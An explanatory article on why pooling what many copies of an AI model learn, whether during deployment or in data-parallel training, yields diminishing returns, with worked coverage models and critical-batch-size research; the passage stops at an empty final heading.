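# Diminishing returns when copies of an AI model share what they learn

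## What copies of a model can pass to one another

Once trained, a model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a large file of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each unit of a neural network acts on the units it feeds into, and learning means changing them. A developer can run the file on a thousand machines at once, and each running instance is a copy. The copies start out identical, but they work with different users, do different tasks and make different mistakes, so what one copy learns could help the others. Pooling means combining what several copies have learned so that all of them can use it.

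Pooling has diminishing returns when each further exchange, or each further learning copy, improves performance by less than the one before. The phrase comes from economics, where the tenth labourer on a small field adds less to the harvest than the second. The rate of decline affects how many copies a developer should have learn and how often those copies should exchange results. Anyone forecasting how fast a population of AI systems could improve also needs to estimate how much the thousandth learner would add.

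### Weight updates, rollouts and skill files

The most direct thing a copy can send is a weight update, a list of how much training changed each of its weights. The receiver adds each change to its own corresponding weight, and needs no practice or reading to benefit. This takes almost no computation compared with the training that produced the update. But the update fits only a network with the same layout, and it is reliably useful only to a receiver that started from the same weights, because the weight in a given position has a different function in a differently trained network. A full update is also large, at two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each.

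Developers can reduce the amount of data that copies pass to one another by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Any copy of the same base model can attach the adapter. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, compares the memory one adapter needs to that of a short iPhone video. The article adds that adapters suit small adjustments but cannot handle larger changes of skill.

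A rollout is a recorded attempt at a task. It contains the request, the steps the model took and, usually, a score for the result. The receiver has to train on the recording, which means calculating which changes to its own weights would make the successful steps more likely, or the failed ones less likely, and then making those changes. The receiver therefore has to do the training computation that the sender of a weight update has already done. But the recording is small, and the receiver need not be a copy, since any model that can process the text can learn from it. An attempt might run to 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token needs about 17 bits, so the attempt takes up about 21 kilobytes, roughly a hundred-millionth of the two terabytes above.

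A skill file is a set of written instructions that a model can use without any change to its weights. It might give the order in which to run a company's software tests and the error message that a user can safely ignore. The receiver needs the file in its context window, the text that a model can take in at one time, and must reread it whenever it does the task. It must also interpret the instructions correctly and act on them. A person can open the file and correct a line or delete the whole thing, which nobody can do with a trillion weights. However, the file contains only what its writer managed to put into words.

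If two copies hold the same weights and run the same training procedure, the recording determines the update. The two-terabyte update then contains no information that the 21-kilobyte recording lacks, and sending it only saves the receiver from having to compute it.

### Hinton's argument and Huszár's objection

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, Geoffrey Hinton argues that copies of a model can share what they learn because digital hardware can run exactly the same model on many machines. Thousands of identical agents can study thousands of different datasets and then average their weight changes. A brain, or any computer that exploits the analog quirks of one particular device, learns connection strengths that work only on that device. Its knowledge is lost when it dies unless a younger system has learned to mimic its outputs, a process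 Hinton calls slow and painful.

Written out, a round goes like this. All *n* copies hold the same weights, W. Copy number *i* studies its own data and arrives at a change Δᵢ. Every copy then replaces W with

W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

and all of them are identical again, so they can repeat the procedure for as long as there is data. Hinton has described the operation in slightly different terms on different occasions. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, which carries his abstract for a lecture of June 2025, has the copies averaging their weights. For copies that set out from the same W this gives the same result as averaging the changes. In a podcast interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, he has them sharing the gradient, which is the direction of small change that would reduce the model's errors fastest. Sharing gradients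 amounts to pooling after every single step of training.

Hinton argues that copies of a model share knowledge better than people do because they have more bandwidth. In January 2023 he told the radio host Brooke Gladstone, in *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, that 10,000 copies on 10,000 computers could share what they learned through their connection strengths, while two people have only the bottleneck of language. He gave Mitchell figures of about a trillion bits for each exchange between copies with a trillion weights and perhaps 100 bits for a sentence. That is a ratio of ten billion, in line with his statement that copies are billions of times better at sharing. The phrase in the Bristol abstract is "millions of times more efficient". The thousandfold difference matters little, but it shows that these figures are illustrations of scale and not measurements.

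Hinton also makes an argument about time, which seems stronger because it does not depend on counting bits. A computer can process stored images far faster than a brain could, so a single network might see them all. But an agent that acts in the world has to wait for the world to respond. If it deals with other agents who take a while to reply, a faster chip won't give it more experience per day, so the way to get more is to run many copies in parallel.

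Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, raises a more serious objection to the bandwidth figures than their imprecision. He argues that the advantage depends on how much each copy learns from one interaction. A trillion bits is the capacity of the channel. A copy that has read only one sentence since the last exchange still sends a trillion numbers, but they are all determined by that sentence and the weights the receivers already hold. The exchange therefore carries at most the sentence's 100 bits of useful information.

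If a copy can extract *b* bits of useful information from an interaction, then *n* copies that have one interaction each can gain at most *n* × *b* bits between them, however much bandwidth they have for sharing. A person who learned a thousand times as much from the same interaction would keep level with a thousand perfectly pooled copies. One can reply to this objection on Hinton's behalf that copies are cheap to make, so numbers can make up for slow learning, and that chatbots do know far more than any individual. Both points are fair, but numbers make up for slow learning only while each added copy contributes something the others lack. A thousand copies that have all answered the same question together learn little more than one copy would, so the relevant quantity is new information per interaction.

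### Marginal value

Marginal value is what one more learner, exchange or shared item adds to performance, given what the copies already share. Suppose a job involves 100 skills and each copy knows a random half of them. If one copy learns everything a peer knows, it gains 25 skills on average, because the peer knows about half of the 50 it lacks. A second peer adds 12.5 on average, half of the remaining 25, and a third adds 6.25. The tenth adds only about a twentieth of one skill, though it knows as much as the first did, because the receiver already has almost all the skills.

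How steep the decline is depends on how much each copy knows. If each peer knows a fraction *p* of the skills, chosen at random, the *k*-th peer adds on average

100 × p × (1 − p)ᵏ

skills. With *p* at one half this gives the series above. With *p* at one tenth the first three peers add 9, 8.1 and 7.29, a far gentler slope, and after all three the copy still knows only about 34 of the 100. Ignorant copies gain less from each meeting but go on gaining for longer. The formula also assumes that the halves are independent. If every copy learned the same 50 skills, the first peer would add nothing, and if the first peer happened to know precisely the missing 50, it would add all of them and leave the second with nothing to give.

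Averaging produces a different curve. Suppose *n* copies each estimate the same quantity, say how often a certain repair works, and their errors are independent with variance σ². (Variance is the average squared error around the true value, for estimates that are right on average.) Then the average of the *n* estimates has variance

σ² / n

because adding the estimates multiplies the variance by *n*, and dividing their sum by *n* divides it by *n*². Going from one copy to two removes half of the original variance. Going from nine to ten removes one ninetieth. A hundred copies shrink the typical error, the square root of the variance, only tenfold. This bears directly on the procedure Hinton describes, since a gradient from a limited sample of data is a noisy estimate of the gradient that all the data would give. Here too independence carries the weight: whatever part of the error all copies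 have in common survives the averaging, no matter how many of them take part.

In both cases the gains shrink but remain above zero. Gains can also stop entirely. If ten of the 100 skills never come up in any copy's work, pooling cannot take a copy past 90, and copies that already share those 90 gain nothing from another exchange. Adding more copies does not help unless one of them learns something new.

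Gains can also turn negative when taking in a peer's knowledge damages what the receiver had. New training can overwrite old abilities, and a wrong instruction can displace a sound habit. If each exchange in the example also removes ten abilities outside the hundred, the first peer brings a net gain of 15 and the second a net gain of 2.5, but the third brings a net loss of 3.75. After the third exchange, the copy is still 13.75 better off than if it had never shared, and the running total falls below zero only at the fifth. A negative marginal value therefore means that the copies should have stopped earlier, but not necessarily that sharing was a mistake.

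### What to compare sharing with

A group of copies that share what they learn will nearly always outperform a single copy, but this is weak evidence that sharing helps. The group also had more attempts, more data and more computing, any of which could explain the result. To isolate the effect of sharing, an experimenter needs a matched-cost comparison, which tests the group against the same number of copies that do not share, at equal total spending.

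In the example with 100 skills, the benefit of sharing depends on whether anyone can tell which copy has the right answer. A copy knows 50 skills on its own and an average of 93.75 after meeting three peers, but four copies that never exchange anything also know an average of 93.75 between them. If the developer can send each task to a copy that knows how to do it, or can let all four try and keep the answer that passes a check, the group performs just as well without sharing. Sharing still saves effort in that case, because one copy does the work of four and nobody needs the check. If no one can tell which copy is right, before or after the attempt, sharing adds the full 43.75 skills.

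Equal spending matters as much as equal numbers when comparing copies that share with copies that do not. Moving weights, training on rollouts and reading files all cost money, so the copies that do not share should get the same budget to spend on learning alone. Suppose the money needed to learn from one peer would otherwise buy enough practice to learn five skills. The first three peers add 25, 12.5 and 6.25 skills, so each is worth the cost. The fourth adds only 3.125, so it makes sense to stop at three, even though a test that left out the cost would still show an improvement from the fourth.

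### How far deployed models learn

All of this assumes that copies learn, but most copies in use do so only in a limited sense. Continual learning is learning that persists between sessions after a model is deployed. Transformer reported that, at the start of 2026, developers still froze a frontier model's weights when they released it. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change those weights. When Anthropic's model Claude seems to remember someone, it is using a separate store of information from earlier chats.

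Developers freeze a deployed model's weights partly because, if every piece of feedback changed them, hostile users could train the model to be abusive. Even with well-meaning users, enough updates could gradually erase its original training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models. Developers work around it by mixing old data with the new, training LoRA adapters, lengthening the context window (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens, or some 25 novels) and letting the model look things up in an external database. The last two methods give the model new text without changing its weights, so deployed copies can pass notes to one another at any time, whereas a weight update has to wait until the developer trains the model.

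Opinions differ on how long models will lack continual learning. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this a huge problem that would not be solved in the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI is among those who doubt that the question matters so much, because he expects that scaling up present systems will yield something indistinguishable from human learning. The disagreement matters because a model that kept learning could in theory learn every job in the digital world.

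The most discussed technical proposals have come from Google. Its Titans design, of December 2024, puts a small memory module beside a frozen core model and lets the module change its own weights whenever something surprising happens. Nested Learning, of November 2025, gives a network fast layers that adapt at once and slow layers that stay stable. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, while estimates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro run to a trillion, and its tests measured how well it kept old memories, not whether it could acquire new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the work was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it probably just makes a model forget a little less. By his standard, a system must gather its own training data from new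 experience, work out what problem it faces and absorb the lesson without losing older ones. No one had yet demonstrated that in a single model, let alone in copies that exchange what they learned.

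## Copies deployed in the same job

Suppose a company deploys a thousand copies of one model as management consultants. Each copy learns on the job from different clients, and the developer periodically pools what they learn. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects arrangements like this to drive most AI progress once continual learning works well. He also expects the second thousand consultants to learn less than the first.

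### Patel's argument

Patel starts from the observation that people get better at things mostly through relevant experience. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make AI better at an accelerating rate, describe systems writing code for smarter successors or designing better chips. Patel thinks these accounts neglect a bigger source of improvement, which is billions of human-like systems working throughout the economy and merging everything they learn. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a commentary on his views, quotes a bolder version from June 2025, in which pooled job experience might produce an explosion even if nobody improved the algorithms further.

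Patel thinks the experience has to come from real jobs because so much of what a worker needs to know is local. A biologist told him over dinner that she had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel answers that nobody would gain by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and another for the laboratory's next small task. Developers can train a model once to use a web browser and every copy will have that skill, but they can't prepare a copy for the hundred small judgements that a particular job requires each day.

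Patel credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with a suggestion for how the pooling might work. Agents would do jobs, earn money and bring what they had learned back to a central "hive mind" model. The central model would learn from a batch of agents at a time through distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. Each agent might have only a general reasoning ability, which the researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the cognitive core, plus the knowledge and skills for its own job. Because distillation works on outputs, the agents could differ in size and design from the central model, unlike Hinton's copies, which average their weights.

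The suggestion leaves open how experience from a job gets into the weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay Patel published in June 2026, describes one candidate, on-policy self-distillation. One version of the model, the teacher, has a long work session in its context window. Another, the student, has the same weights but no record of the session. The student attempts a task. At each token of the attempt, the teacher calculates its own probabilities for the next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After enough training, the student behaves as though the session were in its context window.

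Nobody has to score the outcome, and the student gets a correction at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it one score for the whole attempt. But the corrections lose their value after a serious mistake, because the rest of the attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken. Patel thinks developers can fix this by having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

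A copy could instead keep all its old sessions in context, but that takes far too much memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes for each token it holds in context. That is some 35 million times more than the size of its weights divided by the number of tokens it trained on, which is about 0.075 bits per token. A context that grew with every session of every copy would soon exceed any machine's memory, so copies have to pool what they learn on this scale through the weights.

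Patel argues that learning from deployment will probably have diminishing returns. The first 1,000 copies working as consultants each learn a great deal, and the next 1,000 each learn less. He doubts that consulting has enough unusual problems for the millionth copy to see something very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He would not be surprised if the gains followed a power law, in which every doubling of the number of copies deployed reduces the remaining errors by the same factor. Training on text behaves this way as computing power grows, and Patel calls such a law "as weak as exponential growth is strong". This is one of several reasons he expects that the first company to make continual learning work won't gain a runaway lead. He also expects continual learning to arrive in stages, with a partial version in 2026 and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years later.

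### A model of what the copies have covered

Patel gives neither data nor a derivation for the power law, but a simple model shows when one would arise. The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers come from arithmetic, not measurement. A job consists of distinct situations, and each time a copy deals with a client it meets situation *i* with probability pᵢ. One encounter is enough to learn how to handle a situation, and the lesson reaches every copy at once. The probability that *N* encounters have all missed situation *i* is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The uncovered share, meaning the probability that the next encounter brings a situation no copy has met, is therefore

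Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

where the sum runs over all the situations. If each copy has had one encounter, *N* is also the number of copies.

This example compares two jobs. The uniform job has 1,000 equally likely situations. The long-tailed job has infinitely many, with pᵢ proportional to 1/i². Its most common situation accounts for 61% of encounters, the tenth most common for 0.6%, and the hundredth for about one encounter in 16,000.

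| Encounters pooled | Uniform job, uncovered share | Long-tailed job, uncovered share | Long-tailed job, distinct situations met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% | 43 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 1.5% | 61 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | 0.07% | 1,380 |

In the uniform job, the first thousand encounters reduce the uncovered share by 63 percentage points, and the second thousand reduce it by another 23. The decline is exponential, with each thousand encounters multiplying the uncovered share by 0.37. By 10,000 encounters, the copies have almost nothing left to learn.

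In the long-tailed job, the uncovered share is close to 0.69/√N once *N* is large. This result comes from replacing (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ with the nearly equal exp(−Npᵢ) and replacing the sum with an integral over *i* from zero to infinity. The integral equals ½√(πc/N), where *c* = 6/π² is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The uncovered share therefore follows a power law, in which doubling the number of encounters multiplies the share by about 0.71 and halving the share takes four times as many encounters. The early decline is much steeper than in the uniform job because a few common situations make up most of the work. The first thousand encounters reduce the uncovered share by 98 percentage points, the second thousand by 0.6, and the next 998,000 by 1.5.

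The power depends on how heavy the tail is. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/iᵃ, with *a* greater than one, the uncovered share falls in proportion to *N* raised to the power −(1 − 1/a). Halving the share takes 2.8 times as many encounters when *a* is 3, eight times as many when *a* is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many when *a* is 1.1. The power law eventually breaks down if the list of situations is finite. If the long-tailed job had only its first hundred situations, the curve would bend downwards after a few tens of thousands of encounters and then fall exponentially, as in the uniform job.

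So a power law in the number of copies needs a long tail of rare situations, and Patel doubts that consulting has one. His guess is hard to reconcile with his remark about the millionth consultant. Without a long tail, the gains should shrink faster than a power law predicts. If the gains do follow a power law, late copies must still be meeting new situations, although these may be too rare to affect average performance much.

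If 1,000 copies have 200 encounters each, and we ignore the drawbacks of pooling, then pooling lowers each copy's uncovered share from 82% to zero in the uniform job and from 4.9% to 0.15% in the long-tailed job. The share starts lower in the long-tailed job because a copy meets the common situations without any help. Pooling does far more for the uniform job, but 50 copies would get nearly all of the benefit there, whereas in the long-tailed job the thousandth copy still helps very slightly.

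### When rare situations matter as much as common ones

The uncovered share weights each situation by how often it comes up. This is the right measure if every unfamiliar encounter does the same harm, but a rare one often does much more. An accountant sees thousands of ordinary invoices for each case of fraud, and missing the fraud costs far more than misfiling an invoice. If the harm from one occurrence of a situation is inversely proportional to its frequency, then all situations matter equally, and the right measure is the number of distinct situations the copies have met.

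In the long-tailed job, the number of distinct situations found grows as about 1.4√N, from 43 at a thousand encounters to 1,380 at a million. A developer that stopped at a thousand encounters would miss 97% of the lessons from a million. About 945 of the situations, or two thirds of the total, first appear in the last 900,000 encounters.

No single late copy adds much to this. The chance that the next situation is new equals the uncovered share, so the millionth copy has about one chance in 1,450 of meeting anything new. Patel is probably right that this copy would have nothing important to report, but that doesn't mean a developer could do without the last 900,000. Treating all situations as equally important is also an extreme assumption, because it puts no limit on the total value of learning when the list of situations is endless. Most jobs presumably fall somewhere between the two measures.

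Late copies can also matter because their encounters may help an employer reach the point where it can stop supervising. Suppose an employer keeps a person on hand until unfamiliar situations make up less than one encounter in a hundred. In the long-tailed job, the copies need about 4,800 pooled encounters to meet that standard. If the standard is one in a thousand, they need about 480,000. The further improvement is only 0.9 percentage points, but it lets the employer do without the person's salary. In the uniform job, the copies need about 4,600 encounters for the first standard and 6,900 for the second, so the stricter standard requires relatively few more. Where the tail is long, a developer might reasonably pay for hundreds of thousands of encounters that hardly change the average.

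### Changing jobs and private knowledge

Lessons expire because real jobs change, as when clients adopt new software or governments rewrite tax rules. Suppose a lesson stays valid for one month and each of 1,000 copies has 20 encounters a month. The pool then never holds more than 20,000 useful encounters, however many years the copies work. In the long-tailed job, the uncovered share settles at about 0.5%. More months of work would not reduce it, but increasing the number of copies to 4,000 would halve it. In a job that never changed, experience would accumulate until an extra copy added almost nothing to what the pool covers, but change prevents this by making old lessons useless.

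Private knowledge has the opposite effect. In his June 2026 essay, Patel gives examples of what a worker can learn only in one place, such as how an organisation's parts fit together, how to cooperate with the people there, and what commonly goes wrong. He argues that such knowledge cannot go into a shared training run.

Suppose 30% of each copy's encounters involve situations peculiar to its employer, with a long tail of their own. After 200 encounters, a copy has had 60 private ones, and unfamiliar private situations still come up in about 2.7% of all its work. Adding more copies can't reduce that figure. If 1,000 copies pool what they know about the other 70% of the job, unfamiliar shared situations come up in only 0.13% of the work, and with 10,000 copies this falls to 0.04%. The developer would gain far more by getting each copy to learn faster from its own employer than by adding copies.

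### Slow learners in large numbers

Assuming that one encounter is enough overstates how quickly today's systems learn. If a lesson takes *k* encounters and *k* is large, the uncovered share in the long-tailed job becomes about 0.78√(k/N) once the copies have met the most common situations often enough. The share still follows a power law, but the copies need somewhat more than *k* times as many encounters to bring it down to the same level.

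Slow learning can also make returns rise before they fall. If a lesson takes 1,000 encounters, the central model learns nothing usable from the first thousand consultants, who have one encounter each. After the second thousand report, the most common situation has come up about 1,200 times, so the model can handle 61% of the work. The second thousand therefore add more than the first, contrary to Patel's expectation. Real learning is more gradual than this all-or-nothing rule, but returns can still rise at first wherever a lesson needs a minimum of evidence.

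A reader commenting on Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that having many copies can make up for a model learning poorly from each example. Together, the copies could identify a skill they lack, build training tasks for it and update the model. The reader says they might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, they would still learn new jobs faster than people do.

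The coverage model supports this, within limits. In the long-tailed job, a person who learns from single encounters has an uncovered share of 4.9% after 200 encounters. If copies need 1,000 encounters for every lesson and have had 200 each, about 1,300 of them match the person, and 10,000 reduce the uncovered share to 1.7%. The number of copies needed to match a person depends heavily on how slowly the copies learn. Patel's June 2026 essay gives a figure of one millionth for how efficiently models learn from data during training, compared with people, and at that rate it would take about 1.3 million copies. Adding copies does not help with private knowledge, because a copy that needs 1,000 examples and has had 60 private encounters cannot get the rest from other copies.

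The reader makes an exception for tasks that copies cannot do in parallel. Nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars, so a collective could not learn to win wars in this way. Patel has a similar list, which includes building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election, but some of these are easier to spread across copies than others. Many court cases go on at once, and 1,000 copies could in principle argue 1,000 of them. They could not, however, argue the same case 1,000 times with small changes, which is how developers now find out which step of an attempt made it succeed. They would also wait months or years for each verdict, so each copy would learn little from its case, and slowly. There are so few wars that extra copies would have none to learn from.

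### Whether deployment is the only source

All these calculations assume that copies can learn to handle a situation only by working in the world. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this is close to the truth for most jobs. Outside programming, the text AI companies train on mostly describes tasks or gives advice about them, and seldom records the steps someone took to do them. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary and never on games. He doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because success often depends on what customers or voters prefer, which is revealed only when they act. If he is right, deployed copies bring back knowledge that no amount of computing inside a data centre could replace, provided customers agree to share it.

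Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues the opposite. It accepts that today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy, but argues that AI systems superhuman at AI research could first invent an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, so nobody would have to collect millions of recorded attempts at every job.

In the coverage model such an algorithm lowers *k*, but even if each lesson takes only one encounter, some copy still has to have that encounter. Reed likewise says that greater efficiency achieves nothing where there are no relevant data. But the coverage model is biased in his favour because it treats every situation as unrelated to every other. A good consultant handles many new problems by reasoning from ones she has already met. An AI that generalised as well would have fewer situations to learn separately,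 so the late copies would add less than the model implies. Reed's argument is stronger for facts that nobody could work out in advance, such as what a particular market will pay for, than for skills that carry over between problems.

### Evidence from deployed products

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests edits and learns to predict which ones programmers will accept. Patel wrote in a June 2026 essay that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, all of which train the model towards the same objective. He added that every online-learning model successfully released so far has had to learn the same thing across millions of users, rather than different things for different users.

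Cursor's example is good evidence that a company can keep updating weights from deployment. It provides little evidence about Patel's power law, which concerns how much each further million requests improves the suggestions, because the 400 million figure measures only the volume of data. Patel cites no measurement of that improvement in either essay. Code completion is also an unusually easy case, because a programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion almost at once, while a consultant's client may take years to find out whether the advice was good.

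AI companies are already accumulating the data needed for a better test. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing goes to serving users, and complains that this does almost nothing to improve the model. With the users' permission, a developer could retrain one model on the records of 1,000 copies in the same job, then start again with 10,000 and with 100,000, spending the same amount on each run. It could then count the errors each version makes at clients where none of the copies had worked. On a graph of errors against copies, with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law would appear as a straight line. The line would bend downwards if the job had no long tail, and level off if most of the remaining errors came from private knowledge.

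## Copies that average their updates during training

Developers also pool what copies learn during a model's initial training. The usual method, data-parallel training, works like the rounds Hinton describes, except that the copies pool after every step. Each copy predicts each next token in a different batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions were. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights.

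If ten copies process 100 examples each, the average of their ten gradients equals the average gradient over all 1,000 examples. A single model that processed all 1,000 examples before changing its weights would take the same step. One model could therefore learn the same things from the same data, but the copies save time. One copy that changes its weights after every 100 examples needs 10,000 consecutive steps to get through a million examples, while ten copies need 1,000. Training is ten times faster only if each larger step improves the model as much as ten smaller ones, which depends on how noisy the gradients are.

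### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a larger batch improves a single step. Let W be the model's weights and L(W) its loss averaged over all the data it might train on. G is the gradient of L, which strictly points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. A batch of B examples gives an estimate of G that is right on average and has covariance Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L and describes how the slope changes as the weights move. If training subtracts the estimated gradient times a step size ε from W, the expected loss after the step is approximately

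L(W) − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here |G|² is the squared length of G, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The middle term is the progress from moving downhill. The last term contains two costs, which both grow with the square of the step size. GᵀHG is the cost of overshooting as the slope changes along the way, and tr(HΣ)/B is the cost of noise. With the best choice of ε, the expected improvement is

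ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

where ΔL_max = |G|⁴/(2GᵀHG) is the improvement from a perfect gradient and B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG) is the gradient noise scale, measured in examples. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the noise scale reduces to tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of one example's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient.

The same formula gives the cost of a whole run. Let S_min be the number of steps that would reach a given loss with perfect gradients. If the noise scale stays constant, a run with batch size B needs S = S_min(1 + B_noise/B) steps. It processes E = B × S examples, which equals E_min(1 + B/B_noise), where E_min = B_noise × S_min is the number of examples that very small batches would need. S/S_min − 1 is therefore B_noise/B, and E/E_min − 1 is B/B_noise. Multiplying them gives

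(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

A developer can approach the minimum number of steps or the minimum number of examples, but not both. When the batch size B equals the noise scale, the run takes twice the minimum of each. Batches larger than this critical batch size mostly waste computation.

If the noise scale equals the amount of data that 100 copies process in one step, *n* copies achieve *n*/(*n* + 100) of the maximum improvement.

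| Copies | Share of the maximum improvement per step | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 101 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 9% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1.01 | 101 |

The first copy adds 0.99 percentage points to the improvement per step, the hundredth adds 0.25 and the thousandth 0.008. Sharing helps a great deal up to about the hundredth copy. A hundred copies that never exchanged gradients would each need 101 times the minimum number of steps, so averaging gradients gets all of them to the same loss about 50 times sooner, with the same computation per step. A developer who wants only one trained model could let one copy work alone, which would take about half as much data in total but 50 times as many steps as a hundred copies sharing gradients.

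The table also shows that pooling a large amount of experience in one step is wasteful. If 10,000 copies average their gradients once, that step achieves 99% of the maximum improvement possible in one step. A developer who had stored their data could instead divide it into 100 batches, each the size that 100 copies would process, and take 100 steps in succession. Each step would achieve 50% of the maximum, so together they would achieve about 50 times the maximum improvement of a single step. The additional copies' data is still valuable, but the model can benefit from it only by updating its weights and then computing new gradients with the updated weights.

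The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with a well-chosen step size and looks only one step ahead. McCandlish and colleagues tested it on tasks from image recognition to video games, and the trade-off between steps and examples fitted most of their runs well. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. The smallest critical batch size they measured was 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers. For agents playing the video game Dota 2 in teams of five, the noise scale was at least 10 million observations, but the researchers lacked the resources to measure the critical batch size. The noise scale was lower in a restricted one-against-one version of the game, and they suspect this is because teams of five meet a greater variety of situations. If so, more copies can usefully learn at once when the work is more varied.

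### Why the useful number of copies rises during training

Early in training, a model makes the same basic errors on almost every example, so a few examples are enough to show how its weights should change. Later, different examples produce different corrections, which largely cancel out when averaged. The true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum of the loss, while the variation between examples stays roughly constant. If the gradient falls to a third of its length, the simplified noise scale rises ninefold, and in the example above it takes 900 copies to achieve half the maximum improvement. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size typically grew at least tenfold during a training run.

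There is room for more copies because each one's data has become a weaker guide to the right direction, not because each copy has become more productive. If the curvature stays the same, the maximum improvement in this example falls to a ninth of its earlier value, and the original 100 copies achieve only a tenth of that smaller maximum.

### Measurements on language models

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit directly on OLMo, a family of open language models. From a saved point in training, they started several branches with different batch sizes and ran each on two billion tokens. They took the critical batch size to be the largest batch whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller one. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, it began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096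 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. If each copy handled 16 documents at a time, a batch of that size could be split among 256 copies.

The gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than these measurements, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. The simplified noise scale rests on assumptions that language-model training does not meet, including equal curvature in every direction. Developers also generally use Adam, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that rescales the gradient for each weight. McCandlish's formula explains why returns diminish, but developers cannot rely on it to calculate how many copies are too many.

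Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-weight model with a batch that grew from 1,024 documents to 4,096 as the limit rose. This run took 43% fewer steps than one with a constant batch of 1,024 and finished with a loss of 2.543, compared with 2.549. A third run, which used 4,096 documents throughout, took 75% fewer steps than the 1,024-document run and finished at 2.551, so exceeding the limit early in training did little harm in this case. However, the 1,024-document run did slightly better than both on a separate test of predicting correct answers to questions.

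Earlier work had asked whether the limit rises because models get bigger or because they train on more data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, defined this limit, the critical batch size, as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would if doubling the batch always halved the steps. In models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights, making the model eight times larger and increasing the data in proportion multiplied the limit by about 2.7. With the amount of data held fixed, the same increase in size multiplied it by only about 1.2.

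*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the resulting rule in tokens, as

B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

where B* is the critical batch size and D the total number of training tokens. This comes to about 390,000 tokens for a run on one billion tokens and about 4.1 million for a run on 152 billion. A hundred times as much data supports only about nine times as many copies, so each copy has to process about eleven times as much. More copies cannot keep a larger run as short as a smaller one without wasting data.

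The exact limit depends on the training method and on how much extra loss a developer will tolerate. For a run on 10.4 billion tokens, the rule gives 1.2 million tokens per batch. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, at that training length, the best loss varied by less than 0.001 between batch sizes of 256,000 and one million tokens, and stayed within 0.004 at two million. It treats all these batch sizes as below the critical size.

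Recent work disputes another implication of McCandlish's trade-off, that smaller batches always need less data. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size, which concerns the trade-off between time and computation, from the optimal batch size, which gives the best final performance. In the formula from *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), this optimum can be larger than a single example. A developer whose batch is below the optimum could add copies and get a better model from the same data in less time.

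### Copies that train apart between exchanges

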